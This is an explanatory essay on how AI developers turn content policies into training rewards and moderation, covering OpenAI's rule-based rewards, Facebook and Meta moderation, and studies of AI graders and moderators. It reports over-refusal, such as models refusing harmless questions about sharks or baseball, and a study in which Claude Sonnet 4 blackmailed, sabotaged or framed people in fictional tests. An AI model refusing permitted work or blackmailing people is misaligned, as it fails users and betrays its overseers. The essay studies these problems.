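The researchers didn't choose the weights themselves. For each prompt, they had a model write four answers of known quality, for example a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with disallowed content. The policy determines how these should rank. A program then looked for weights that would make the total reward follow that ranking, by minimizing the average of

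max(0, 1 + R_tot(worse answer) − R_tot(better answer))

over pairs of answers. The penalty is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. In the example, the warm answer beats the curt one by 2.1 points under the soft-refusal weights, so that pair adds no penalty. With only a few dozen weights to fit, the calculation takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. When the researchers set the weights by hand, the trained models generally refused more harmless requests.

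The weights also depend on an automatic classifier, which decides what type of response a request calls for before the grader sees an answer. If the classifier puts a request in the wrong category, the request gets the wrong weights, however accurate the grader is. Human labelers agreed with the classifier on 96% of the requests it marked for a soft refusal and 90% of those it marked for a hard refusal, but on only 85% of those it marked for compliance.

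### What the experiments measured

People still had to label 518 answers by hand so that the researchers could write and test the grader's prompts. The labeled set had 268 answers for compliance, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft refusals. DeepMind had collected more than 14,000 annotated conversations for Sparrow, its earlier chatbot with written rules.

The grader's accuracy on those 518 answers depended heavily on its size. The smallest model averaged about 44%, worse than chance, and the next two averaged 68% and 75%. The largest, roughly the size of GPT-4, averaged 94%. It was more than 99% accurate at identifying threatening language but only 83% accurate at judging whether an answer fully complied, probably because that requires knowing whether the answer is complete and correct. The researchers had adjusted the prompts by hand using the same answers, so these figures are probably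 somewhat too high.

The researchers trained models with graders of different sizes. The models were about equally safe, but those trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests, a problem that a safety score would not reveal.

For the main comparison, OpenAI trained a helpful-only model with no safety data, a human-feedback model that also learned from annotators' safety ratings, and a model with rule-based rewards. Researchers on the team then judged the answers without knowing which model had written each one.

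| Model | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human feedback | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages, a and b, as 2ab / (a + b), so a model has to do well on both to score highly. The rule-based model scored highest. It also did about as well as the others on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, so the safety training didn't noticeably reduce its capabilities.

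The rule-based model's F1 score is less impressive given that the helpful-only model, which had no safety training, still beat the human-feedback model by four points. The score gives equal weight to refusing a harmless request and giving disallowed content. That may be reasonable for rude jokes, but few people would accept it for bomb instructions. On 790 unsafe requests from real chat logs, about 4% of the rule-based model's answers contained disallowed content, compared with 0.2% for the human-feedback model. Given these results, a company that worried mainly about the worst answers could choose human feedback.

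The judges' test set also had 283 requests that called for compliance, 70 that called for a hard refusal, and none that called for a soft refusal, so the score of 97.1 doesn't cover requests from people in distress. OpenAI found separately that its default settings produced poor soft refusals, and it improved them by training on more requests that called for them. The mix of requests therefore affected the model's behavior, though the written policy doesn't specify that mix.

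All these figures measure how well a model conforms to the policy, not whether the policy is good. In the worked example, a company that chose hard refusals for suicidal users would train a model to be curt with them, and an evaluation under the same policy would record each curt answer as ideal. A more realistic case is the paper's example policy, which prefers soft refusals without links or other resources. Under it, the researchers marked down one answer for giving a US suicide hotline number. Leaving out the number avoids misdirecting users in other countries, but a user in the United States might have needed it. A model that asked where the user lived could help both, but OpenAI would not learn that from the grader's accuracy or the F1 score.

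### Sharks, bears and stolen bases

The human-feedback model refused about 15% of harmless requests. When asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, it apologized and said it couldn't assist. The first ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake when it refused to give facts about sharks. In the talk that Iyer published, Willner said OpenAI hadn't wanted ChatGPT to help plan violence or describe it graphically, but the model "wildly over-rotated" and avoided talking about bears as well.

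Nobody has published the training data behind the shark refusals, but Mu and colleagues documented how a similar failure can happen without any annotator making a mistake. Their first human-feedback model refused every harmless request in the test set, and so got a perfect safety score. The researchers traced the problem to gaps in the labeled data. They had told annotators to collect varied answers to each request but hadn't said how many should be refusals. Only a third of the harmless requests came with a refusal marked as a bad answer, and across all the data, good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one. Although safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, the model learned from it to rate refusing nearly as highly as helping.

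The team repaired the data by taking refusals from a list of about 50 and adding them as examples of bad answers to harmless requests. The human-feedback model in the table was trained on this repaired data. A better-planned labeling project might have produced a stronger human-feedback model, so part of the gap between 91.7 and 97.1 may be due to the data rather than the method.

Rule-based rewards avoid this failure. If the model refuses a request marked for compliance, the grader detects the refusal and the reward falls, even if no one has collected a similar example. But the classifier must first put the request in the right category. If it classified a question about shark attacks as violence, the response could be scored with the hard-refusal weights, and training would then reward the refusal.

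Facebook's managers were similarly surprised when moderators in Hyderabad deleted pictures of people kissing. The deletions were visible, so the managers noticed within a day or two. OpenAI's researchers found the universal refusals only after a training run had finished.

### Who decides what the policy says?

Mu and colleagues assume that "a process of deliberation has occurred between relevant stakeholders", whom they don't identify, and that it has produced both policies. They say that designing the policies is outside the paper's scope and that their example doesn't reflect any real content policy.

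This boundary is reasonable for a paper about a training method. It is also useful, because a method that works with any clear policy will enforce a good one as readily as a bad one. But Facebook's history suggests that much of the trouble comes from the content of the policy. The company's rule on black children was precise, and moderators could apply it in seconds. It failed because of what the company had decided to protect.

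Rule-based rewards may also make bad decisions harder to notice. When OpenAI used human feedback, its researchers audited a sample of the annotators' work every week to find gaps in the instructions. An annotator who ranks answers for suicidal users all day might object to the policy, or apply it in a way that makes someone ask why. In the 2024 experiments, members of the research team wrote the grader's prompts, labeled the 518 answers and judged the final models. They knew the policy extremely well, so they were good at checking whether answers followed it but unlikely to read it as an outsider would. The paper acknowledges that moving feedback from people to language models reduces human supervision and could magnify the models' biases. OpenAI suggested combining the two kinds of feedback.

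According to OpenAI's March 2026 explanation, anyone at the company can propose changes to the Model Spec, and dozens of employees have written parts of it. Contributors include researchers, lawyers and people from product, policy and communications. "Cross-functional stakeholders", which in this account means OpenAI's own departments, approve the final version. The public can send feedback, which OpenAI says has led to many changes, but people outside the company have no vote. The process doesn't cover OpenAI's internal content policies, which the company doesn't fully publish.

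The company found that people could often agree once they wrote down the trade-offs precisely enough to see what they disagreed about. That is a good argument for detailed policies, whoever enforces them. Developers have had little outside help writing them. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found that "little independent guidance exists" for model specs, more than two years after OpenAI published its first.

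Willner expected these disputes to get worse as enforcement improved, predicting "more fighting about values". When moderators apply rules badly, people can blame bad results on mistakes, but once a model follows its policy, the remaining complaints are about the policy itself.

### From scores to the text of the policy

Rule-based rewards give the policy text only to the grader, and the model learns from the grader's scores which kinds of answer do well. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, announced in December 2024, describes training the company's reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, directly on the text of its safety specifications. When a request comes in, the model recalls the relevant passage and reasons about how it applies.

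This training also uses the policy in the reward. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, explains that a judge model scores the answers against the specification, and the training uses those scores much as RLHF uses human preferences. Because the judge works from the written specification, no one has to break it into 21 propositions and fit a weight for each.

Knowing the text of the rule on violence should help a model with requests that nobody foresaw, because it can see that the rule concerns planning or glorifying violence. A model that has learned only from scores has to guess why answers about violence did badly, and it may guess that sharks are the problem. A model that knows the text could still misread it, and a user who disagreed with the answer couldn't check it against the rule, because the specifications include internal policies.

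OpenAI's example policy of 2024 sorted each request before the model answered it, and the category determined whether the model should help at all. This works badly when the same question could come from a worried parent or a poisoner. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completion, an approach that bases the reward on whether the answer stays within the safety policy and, if so, how useful it is. A model asked about dangerous combinations of cleaning products could explain which ones to keep apart without describing how to produce as much gas as possible.

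OpenAI also changed the wording of the Model Spec. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that some categories of harmful instruction "require refusal or extra caution". In the October version, OpenAI (2025) replaced "extra caution" with "safe completion". This small edit gives the model something to do besides refuse.

In the same month, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that classify text under any written policy the user supplies. A platform that uses one can change its rules by editing the policy, much as Willner did with GPT-4, instead of labeling thousands of posts to train a new classifier.

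### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic has the best experimental evidence that explaining good behavior can work better than just demonstrating it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied fictional scenarios in which a model working on its own could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, did something like this in 22% of tests.

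The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in similar scenarios, but its rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. They then generated new examples by instructing a model to think carefully about ethics and openness, and removed the instruction before training. The behavior in these examples was as good as before, but the answers also discussed why it was right. After training on the best version of these examples, the model misbehaved in about 3% of tests.

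Training on a dataset that looked nothing like the tests worked equally well with far less text. The dataset consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical problem and the model gave advice in line with Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should think and act. The most important step in preparing the data was having Claude rewrite each answer after being given the relevant section of the constitution. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of tests.

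The most useful finding for a developer choosing between rules and reasons is that training Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios resembling the tests improved its score without fixing much of the underlying problem. After Anthropic trained the model this way, its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models whose training put more emphasis on reasons.

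These experiments don't settle how to write a harm policy. They tested whether a model would do something nearly everyone considers wrong, while a content policy mostly has to set rules where reasonable people disagree. The reasons blackmail is wrong don't determine how much detail a model should give in a story about suicide. Most of the experiments also trained the model to imitate examples rather than using a reward. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning, and that developers still need a way to keep rewards consistent with the constitution.

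### Are AI developers going back to standards?

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI rebuilt the Model Spec on five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend. The other four are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and caring. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". This looks like the opposite of what happened at Facebook, where a one-page list grew into a rulebook because moderators' judgment varied too much.

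But most of the rules that OpenAI dropped were about style. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired most of its detailed style guidance so that a model could adapt to people's preferences. It kept firm safety boundaries and the chain of command, which determines whose instructions count when they conflict. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain as defaults that users and developers can change. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts line by line and found them similar in both philosophy and practice, with the red lines unchanged. He thought the document still consisted of rules of action, unlike Claude's constitution, which emphasizes character, and that the contrast had, if anything, grown.

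OpenAI has moved toward standards for tone and for unfamiliar situations, while keeping rules for the most serious harms. Outsiders can't tell whether its internal content policies have become looser or stricter. Anthropic did not make this shift, because it started in 2022 with short, general principles and wrote longer explanations later.

AI developers can rely on judgment more than Facebook could because models have fewer limitations than human moderators. A developer can give a large language model the whole policy with every decision, even if it runs to hundreds of pages, whereas Willner considered only five or six pages practical for moderators. Using a model also avoids staff turnover, which was high among Airbnb's outsourced trust-and-safety workers, who stayed nine months on average. A developer that uses one grader model gets a single interpretation of a vague word such as "sexual",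 though it may be a poor one.

OpenAI similarly explains that some of its explicit rules made up for models that couldn't reliably work out the right behavior from general principles. For example, an older version of the Model Spec required models to show their work before answering a difficult calculation, which newer models learn to do without the rule. The small yes-or-no propositions of 2024 helped in the same way with graders that made mistakes when given a whole policy.

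Other reasons for having rules apply however intelligent the judge is. A model usually sees only the current conversation and rarely knows who the user is or what they will do with the answer, just as Facebook's moderators couldn't see the history between a bully and a victim. A more intelligent model would still lack those facts. People also disagree about values, and a rule gives them something specific to debate. OpenAI points out that if the only rule were to "be helpful and safe", the public would have no way to debate which content a model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions. When it revised the Model Spec in February 2025, OpenAI said the section on harm was meant to cover every reason for refusing a request. Readers can check a surprising refusal against such a list much more easily than against a value such as care.

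Standards also depend on good examples, because the text alone doesn't show how to decide borderline cases. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October document was that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

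## Whether human and machine judges apply the same rule alike

People who share an employer, a rulebook and a purpose can still disagree about which posts break a rule. In the talk that Iyer published, Willner gave an example from when Facebook was helping to build the databases behind PhotoDNA, a system that platforms use to recognize known images of child sexual abuse. Twelve full-time employees had spent a year reporting such images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects these reports in the United States. When Facebook asked them to decide independently which images to report, they agreed about 40% of the time.

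Willner's 40% figure probably means that all twelve Facebook employees gave the same answer on about 40% of the images. It can't be the share of pairs who agreed, because even if twelve people split six against six on a yes-or-no question, 30 of the 66 possible pairs, or 45%, give the same answer. If each person gave the usual answer with probability p, independently of the others, all twelve would give it with probability p¹², and p¹² = 0.4 makes p about 0.93. Each employee could therefore have agreed with the majority on about 93% of images, even though the group was unanimous on only 40%. This estimate is rough, because Willner was speaking from memory and the disagreements probably clustered on difficult images, but it suggests that the employees were much better at the task than the 40% implies.

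Willner says the moderators in Hyderabad removed photos of people kissing or holding hands under an instruction to take down anything else that was "sexually explicit". They seem to have mostly agreed with each other, but they interpreted the instruction differently from the people in California who wrote it.

Outsiders got a rough look at moderators' mistakes in December 2017. For ProPublica's *Facebook’s Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, reporters collected more than 900 posts from readers and asked Facebook to explain its decisions on 49 of them. Facebook answered as follows:

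| Facebook's answer | Posts |
|---|---|
| Its reviewers had made a mistake | 22 |
| The decision was right | 19 |
| The post broke the rules, but no reviewer had judged it | 6 |
| Not enough information | 2 |

Facebook conceded error in 22 of the 41 decisions it could assess, or 54%. Readers had sent in posts that they thought moderators had got wrong, so this figure doesn't measure Facebook's overall error rate. But some of the mistakes are hard to see as close calls. Facebook removed a comment that read "Death to the Muslims", yet told a reader that an image saying the only good Muslim is a dead one broke no rule. It took the image down after ProPublica asked about it.

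### Classification or values?

Willner blames the failures of moderation mainly on classification, which means deciding whether a post fits a rule. He thinks platforms would be bad at this whatever values they chose, and he compares the public debate about values to a nuclear plant's board spending its meeting discussing the color of the bicycle shed.

One of Willner's examples is the controversy over breastfeeding photos around 2009 and 2010. He thought the hard part was getting a moderation system to distinguish breastfeeding from other nudity the same way every time, and he didn't find the question of whether mothers should be able to post the photos very interesting. Another example is "Napalm Girl", the Vietnam War photograph that Facebook removed and then restored. He argued that a rule allowing every photo that has won a Pulitzer Prize is easy to state, but requires every moderator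 to know which photos those are.

The napalm photograph is a poor example for Willner's argument. Two former employees told Reuters that Facebook's trainers had used it to teach moderators what to remove (Toh, 2016, *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform's Biggest Content Controversies*). The trainers acknowledged its historical significance but said it broke the rules because it showed a naked child, in distress, photographed without her consent. Under that training, a moderator who recognized the picture and knew about its prize should still have deleted it. Willner had left Facebook three years before the incident, which may be why he remembers it differently.

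Facebook's own executives were unsure whether the photograph's value justified keeping it up. The company first defended the removal, saying it was difficult to allow a photograph of a nude child in one case and not in others. A day later it restored the picture and said, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016), that the value of letting people share an image of such historical importance outweighed "the value of protecting the community by removal". The question had already come up at the Associated Press, which, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020), had pushed back against its own photographer, Nick Ut, over the girl's nudity.

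The breastfeeding example supports Willner better, though even there some of the difficulty comes from value questions that the policy writer hasn't answered. When moderators disagree about a photo in which the baby has just let go of the breast, somebody has to decide whether the company allows that much nudity, because looking at the photo more carefully won't settle it.

Showing a disputed post to the people who wrote the rule can help distinguish a moderator's mistake from an unsettled policy. The moderator misclassified the post if they answer at once, but if they start arguing, the company hasn't decided what it wants. ProPublica's inquiry was roughly a test of this kind. Facebook blamed its moderators for 22 decisions and defended 19 that readers considered wrong. Better classification would not have changed two of the decisions it defended. Facebook had left up a photo mocking a black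 man with a caption about food stamps, watermelon and fried chicken, because the post made no specific attack on a protected group, and had removed a woman's comment that "Men really are trash" as an attack based on gender.

Willner's strongest evidence is the exercise with the twelve employees, who disagreed even though nobody at Facebook disputed that the company should report child abuse. On hate speech and nudity, the evidence suggests that unclear values cause much of the disagreement.

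### Small changes in wording

Language models don't get bored or forget parts of the policy, but they are sensitive to details that a human moderator would ignore. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), by Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, all at Spotify, examined what happens when a company puts its moderation policy directly into a model's prompt instead of using it to train moderators or label examples.

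The researchers used 2,115 texts in which users of a large music platform had asked for a playlist. Moderators had already sorted the texts into categories such as hate, self-harm, sexual content and no violation. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the same texts using several versions of the policy that had almost the same meaning. One version had different punctuation, another was more concise, and others used bullet points or longer explanations. The researchers ran each version five times and averaged the results.

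The version of the policy with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and the wordy one was the least. The version with altered punctuation was right 78.90% of the time and the concise version 78.97%. That difference is well within chance, yet the two versions led the model to different verdicts on some of the same texts. Two policies that are each wrong on 21% of texts could disagree on anywhere from almost none of the texts to 42% of them, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would think the two versions interchangeable, even though a user's request could be blocked under one and allowed under the other.

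An editor who only means to tidy the punctuation in a prompt may also change which texts the model blocks. This weakens one of the main attractions of putting rules in a prompt, which is that a company can change them by editing a sentence. Palla and colleagues recommend testing several wordings before adopting one, and recording every change to the prompt and the reason for it.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, go further and argue that a prompt alone can't govern moderation. Their short paper reports no experiment. They say the model developer's instructions override a platform's rules when the two conflict, so a platform that writes a rule is only adding an instruction to a list the developer controls. They also object that moderators work out what a rule means by discussing hard cases, and that a community loses this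 knowledge if a model takes over the discussion. They conclude that models should only assist people in moderation.

The point about priority is sound, but it shows only that a prompt comes with no guarantee. The 22 mistakes that Facebook conceded show that human moderators don't come with one either. Whether a model should do the job depends on how its mistakes compare with theirs, which has to be measured.

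### Applying Bluesky's rules

A September 2026 test comes closer to such a measurement. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,000 posts collected from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. A quarter were random, a quarter were already labeled as harmful by Bluesky, and a quarter closely resembled the labeled posts but had no label. The rest came from verified organizations and were probably harmless.

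Two of the researchers judged every post by Bluesky's categories, and a third settled their disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.813. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means the judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree, so 0.813 is high. The researchers then gave several models Bluesky's full policy and compared the models' verdicts on the random posts with their own.

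| Judge | Share of harmful posts found | Share of flagged posts that were harmful | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 67% | 42% | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 62% | 44% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 12% | 100% | 0.22 |

About 27 in every 1,000 random posts were harmful. Google's Gemini 3.5 found about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 harmless posts. Bluesky's system, which combines automatic tools with human moderators, found about three and wrongly flagged none. With so few harmful posts, small differences between the models may be due to chance, but the gap between any of them and Bluesky is large.

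Whether Gemini's result is better depends on how much a company minds false alarms. The researchers counted 1.14 billion Bluesky posts between March and December 2025. At 15 false alarms per 1,000 posts, Gemini 3.5 would have wrongly flagged about 17 million of them.

Exact rules helped the models, as they had helped Facebook's moderators. Given only category names and short definitions, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flagged posts and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. Examples of past decisions could work about as well as detailed rules. Gemini 3.5 scored 0.59 with typical examples of each category instead of the rules, at nearly three times the cost. Most of the freely downloadable models did worse with examples.

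Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually gave a post the same label, and their disagreements followed patterns. Qwen tended to label adult material as porn where Gemma labeled it sexual or figurative, and it often accepted posts that Gemma labeled rude. The researchers asked each model to cite the rules behind its verdicts. In the disputes over rudeness, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions to it. One post crudely insulted both Christ and the reader. Gemma defensibly labeled it intolerance because it was aimed at Christian feeling, and Qwen, also defensibly, labeled it rude because of the language.

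Two of the researchers then judged which model was right in each disagreement, and their kappa fell to 0.27. When one model flagged rudeness and the other flagged nothing, the researchers chose the same answer only 40% of the time. They had four options (either model, both or neither), which makes agreement harder, but the drop is still large. The higher figure of 0.813 came from a set with many easy posts, and the researchers often disagreed about the posts that divided the models.

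The models may also have been applying different rules from Bluesky's moderators. Bluesky doesn't publish the instructions it gives its human moderators, so the researchers used the published rules of Hive, the company that automates several of its labels. The researchers judged about 16% of the posts Bluesky had labeled harmful to be safe. Bluesky may have made mistakes on those posts, or it may read its own policy more strictly than the researchers do. The test can't show which, because nobody at Bluesky judged the posts again.

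### When the written principles conflict

Some disagreements have no correct answer in the text. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for these in OpenAI's Model Spec. They worked in several steps:

1. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs.
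2. They had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. This produced more than 300,000 distinct scenarios.
3. They collected answers from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored how strongly each answer favored each value, from 0 to 6, and the spread of those scores measured the disagreement.
4. They took samples of the scenarios and had three models judge whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. The majority verdict counted.

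All five OpenAI models failed the check in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1% of the scenarios where they disagreed strongly with each other. The rate was 0.7% in the scenarios with the least disagreement and 9.7% in those with the most.

If five models give very different answers and all of them break the rules, there may be no answer that complies. The researchers found scenarios like this when they read the results. For example, a user might ask for somewhat dangerous information that also has a real use in research. A model would violate the principle "assume best intentions" by refusing and the principles on safety by answering.

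The numbers don't prove that conflicts in the text caused the disagreement, because a difficult request could make models both disagree and fail even under a perfectly clear policy. In about 90% of the scenarios with the most disagreement, at least one of the five models passed, so an answer that complied with the policy was usually possible.

Disagreement among the three judges is better evidence that the text is unclear, since they all had the same Model Spec, request and answer in front of them. Claude Sonnet 4 found a problem with 48% of answers, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each found one with about 36%. Any two of the judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, but some of that agreement is due to chance. Given how often each flagged an answer, Claude and o3 would have agreed about 51% of the time by chance, so their actual 68% gives a kappa of only about 0.34. Kappa for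 all three judges together was 0.42.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 judged the answer compliant because it contained nothing false, but Claude judged it inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. In another, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini accepted the refusal as a polite objection that a conscientious employee might make. Claude considered it a violation because the Model Spec lets users have their own material transformed.

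Zhang and colleagues checked these disputes and concluded that most came from different interpretations rather than a judge's oversight. The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much more capable. But even a more capable judge couldn't tell from the text whether a deliberate omission counts as inaccuracy if OpenAI hadn't decided. Willner's argument faces the same difficulty, since an apparent classification error may come from a value question that the writers left open.

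### Meta's replacement of human reviewers

Meta is now testing AI enforcement on billions of posts. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its content enforcement over the next few years, and that it would rely less on outside contractors. It said AI would help it apply human judgment "more consistently". In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those about appeals against the loss of an account and reports to the police.

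By November, Meta's latest tests had found that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. But employees told the Guardian that the systems missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts they shouldn't have, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. One employee called the change "really a mess". Some of the remaining teams had half or two-thirds of their former staff, so users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected.

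heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. Insiders made similar complaints to the Financial Times, saying that Meta was moving too fast and had too few ways of measuring performance. Meta rejected the criticism and denied that the main purpose was to save money.

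Both accounts could be accurate. In an invented example, human reviewers make 90 mistakes on a batch of English posts and 10 on a smaller batch in another language, while AI makes 67 and 20. The AI's total of 87 is 13% lower than the reviewers' 100, but speakers of the other language face twice as many mistakes. Meta's figure is an average, and the employees were complaining about particular languages and difficult cases. The employees' accounts are anonymous and come from people whose colleagues were losing their jobs, so they can't show how common the problem is. Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing the number of mistakes that reviewers and AI make in each language.

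Meta would also have to explain what it counts as a mistake. The models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If Meta measures mistakes against similar decisions, a low error rate means that the models decide as the reviewers did, including any errors the reviewers shared.

According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for this work and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta said in March that its Community Standards weren't changing as part of the shift to AI. But Gemma and Qwen apply Bluesky's policy differently, so changing the model may well alter which posts stay up even if the wording of the rules stays the same.

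### Three meanings of "consistent"

When Meta says that AI applies judgment more consistently, it could mean any of several things:

- **Repeatability:** the judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same post again.
- **Agreement with the policy author:** the judge gives the verdict that the writer of the rule intended.
- **Correctness:** the verdict serves the purpose of the rule, even where the writer made a mistake.

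Suppose a company wants to keep sexual content off its site and tells moderators to remove sexually explicit photos. A judge looks at 100 photos, of which 20 are pornographic, 20 show people kissing, 10 show breastfeeding and 50 show landscapes. The policy author means to remove the pornography and the breastfeeding photos. But the breastfeeding photos aren't sexual, so removing them is a mistake, as the company would admit if it thought about it. The author is therefore right about 90 of the 100.

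| Judge | Repeatability | Agreement with author | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grader that also removes every kissing photo | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| A person who knows what the author meant but slips at random on one photo in ten | 82% | 90% | 82% |
| A grader that follows the author exactly | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The person's repeatability is 82% because two verdicts on the same photo match if both are right (0.9 × 0.9) or both are slips (0.1 × 0.1). The person is correct on 81 of the 90 photos that the author was right about and, by accident, on one of the other ten, which leaves 18 wrong decisions. The grader that removes kissing photos makes 30 wrong decisions, but it looks far more reliable than the person if a company only checks repeatability.

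Most published figures measure only one of these properties. Willner measured agreement with the rule's author when he found that GPT-4 matched his own decisions more than 90% of the time. Mu and colleagues did the same when they reported 94% accuracy for their largest grader, since they had written its prompts and labeled the answers. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 kept 95% to 96% of their labels when researchers gave them more or less of Bluesky's policy, which is close to a measure of repeatability. Correctness is the hardest to measure because people have to agree on what the rule is for. The 19 decisions that Facebook defended to ProPublica matched the judgment of the rule's author, but readers still thought they were wrong.

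### How a consistent misreading spreads through training

A moderator who misreads a rule wrongly removes some posts, but an automated grader that misapplies one during training changes how the model answers everyone. The grader's consistency makes this worse because it repeats the same error.

A hypothetical policy lets a model write romantic scenes but not explicit sex, and 5% of the training prompts ask for a kissing scene. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it is judged to follow the policy and 0 if not. One developer uses human annotators who understand the policy but misjudge 20% of answers at random. Another uses an automated grader whose only error is to treat all kissing as explicit.

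| | Annotators | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all prompts | 80% | 95% |
| Average reward for writing the kissing scene | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average reward for refusing | 0.2 | 1 |
| Answer that training makes more likely | Writing the scene | Refusing |

The grader is much more accurate overall, but it trains the model to refuse a request that the policy allows. The annotators make four times as many mistakes and still teach the right behavior on every kind of prompt. If judges err at random with probability e, the right answer gets an average score of 1 − e and the wrong one gets e. The difference, 1 − 2e, is positive as long as judges are right more than half the time, and collecting more labels makes the average more reliable. More labels from the grader only repeat its error. Training may also extend the refusals from kissing to other topics, such as dating advice, just as ChatGPT's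 caution about violence extended to sharks.

Human judges can also share a misreading, as the moderators in Hyderabad and the annotators who favored American hotline numbers did. But when a developer hires many annotators, a few of them may read the rule differently, and their disagreement will draw attention to the rule. Running the same grader a thousand times gives no such warning. If the developer also tests the finished model with that grader, the grader will give full marks to each refusal to write a kissing scene.

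None of these studies trained a model on a misread rule to see how far the error spread, so the size of the effect in a real training run is unknown. Majumdar and colleagues offer some evidence that an interpretation learned in training is hard to remove afterward. They tested a newer version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, which Meta had trained on its own list of hazards. On random Bluesky posts, it had an F1 score of 0.14 using that list and 0.24 using Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Some of the gap may come from the unfamiliar task, since Meta had trained Llama Guard to check conversations with chatbots, but the new policy did not undo the earlier training.

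Finding a misreading takes less work before training starts. A developer can have graders from different companies judge the same answers, or give one grader several wordings of the policy, and send every case where the verdicts differ to the person who wrote the rule. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4 by comparing the model's labels with an expert's. Comparing graders with each other saves the expert's time, but it finds only the misreadings that the graders don't share. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 cited Bluesky's rules to justify their labels, about 40% of the 177 rules were never cited by either model. Many of those rules were probably irrelevant to the posts. But if both models had overlooked a relevant one, their labels would have matched, and the person who wrote the policy would have had to read some of the undisputed posts to notice.

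## Meta's leaked standards for chatbots

Until August 2025, Meta's chatbot rules allowed contractors to approve answers that flirted with a child. Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed this on August 14 in two articles about an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints both articles, which were part of the work that won the 2026 prize for beat reporting. The disclosure closely resembles the 2012 and 2017 leaks of Facebook's moderation manuals, except that the chatbot rules covered text and images produced by the company's own software.

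### Who used the standards

The document ran to more than 200 pages and listed Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, as its approvers. Meta used it to tell staff and contractors which chatbot behavior to treat as acceptable when building and training its products. It covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram, which were open to users aged 13 and over.

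Meta wrote that the chatbot answers it labeled "acceptable" were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz explains that an acceptable answer might be a bit unfortunate, but not bad enough for the company to "mess with the model". Similarly, when Facebook's moderators left a post up, it did not mean that Facebook liked it.

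### What the sample answers allowed

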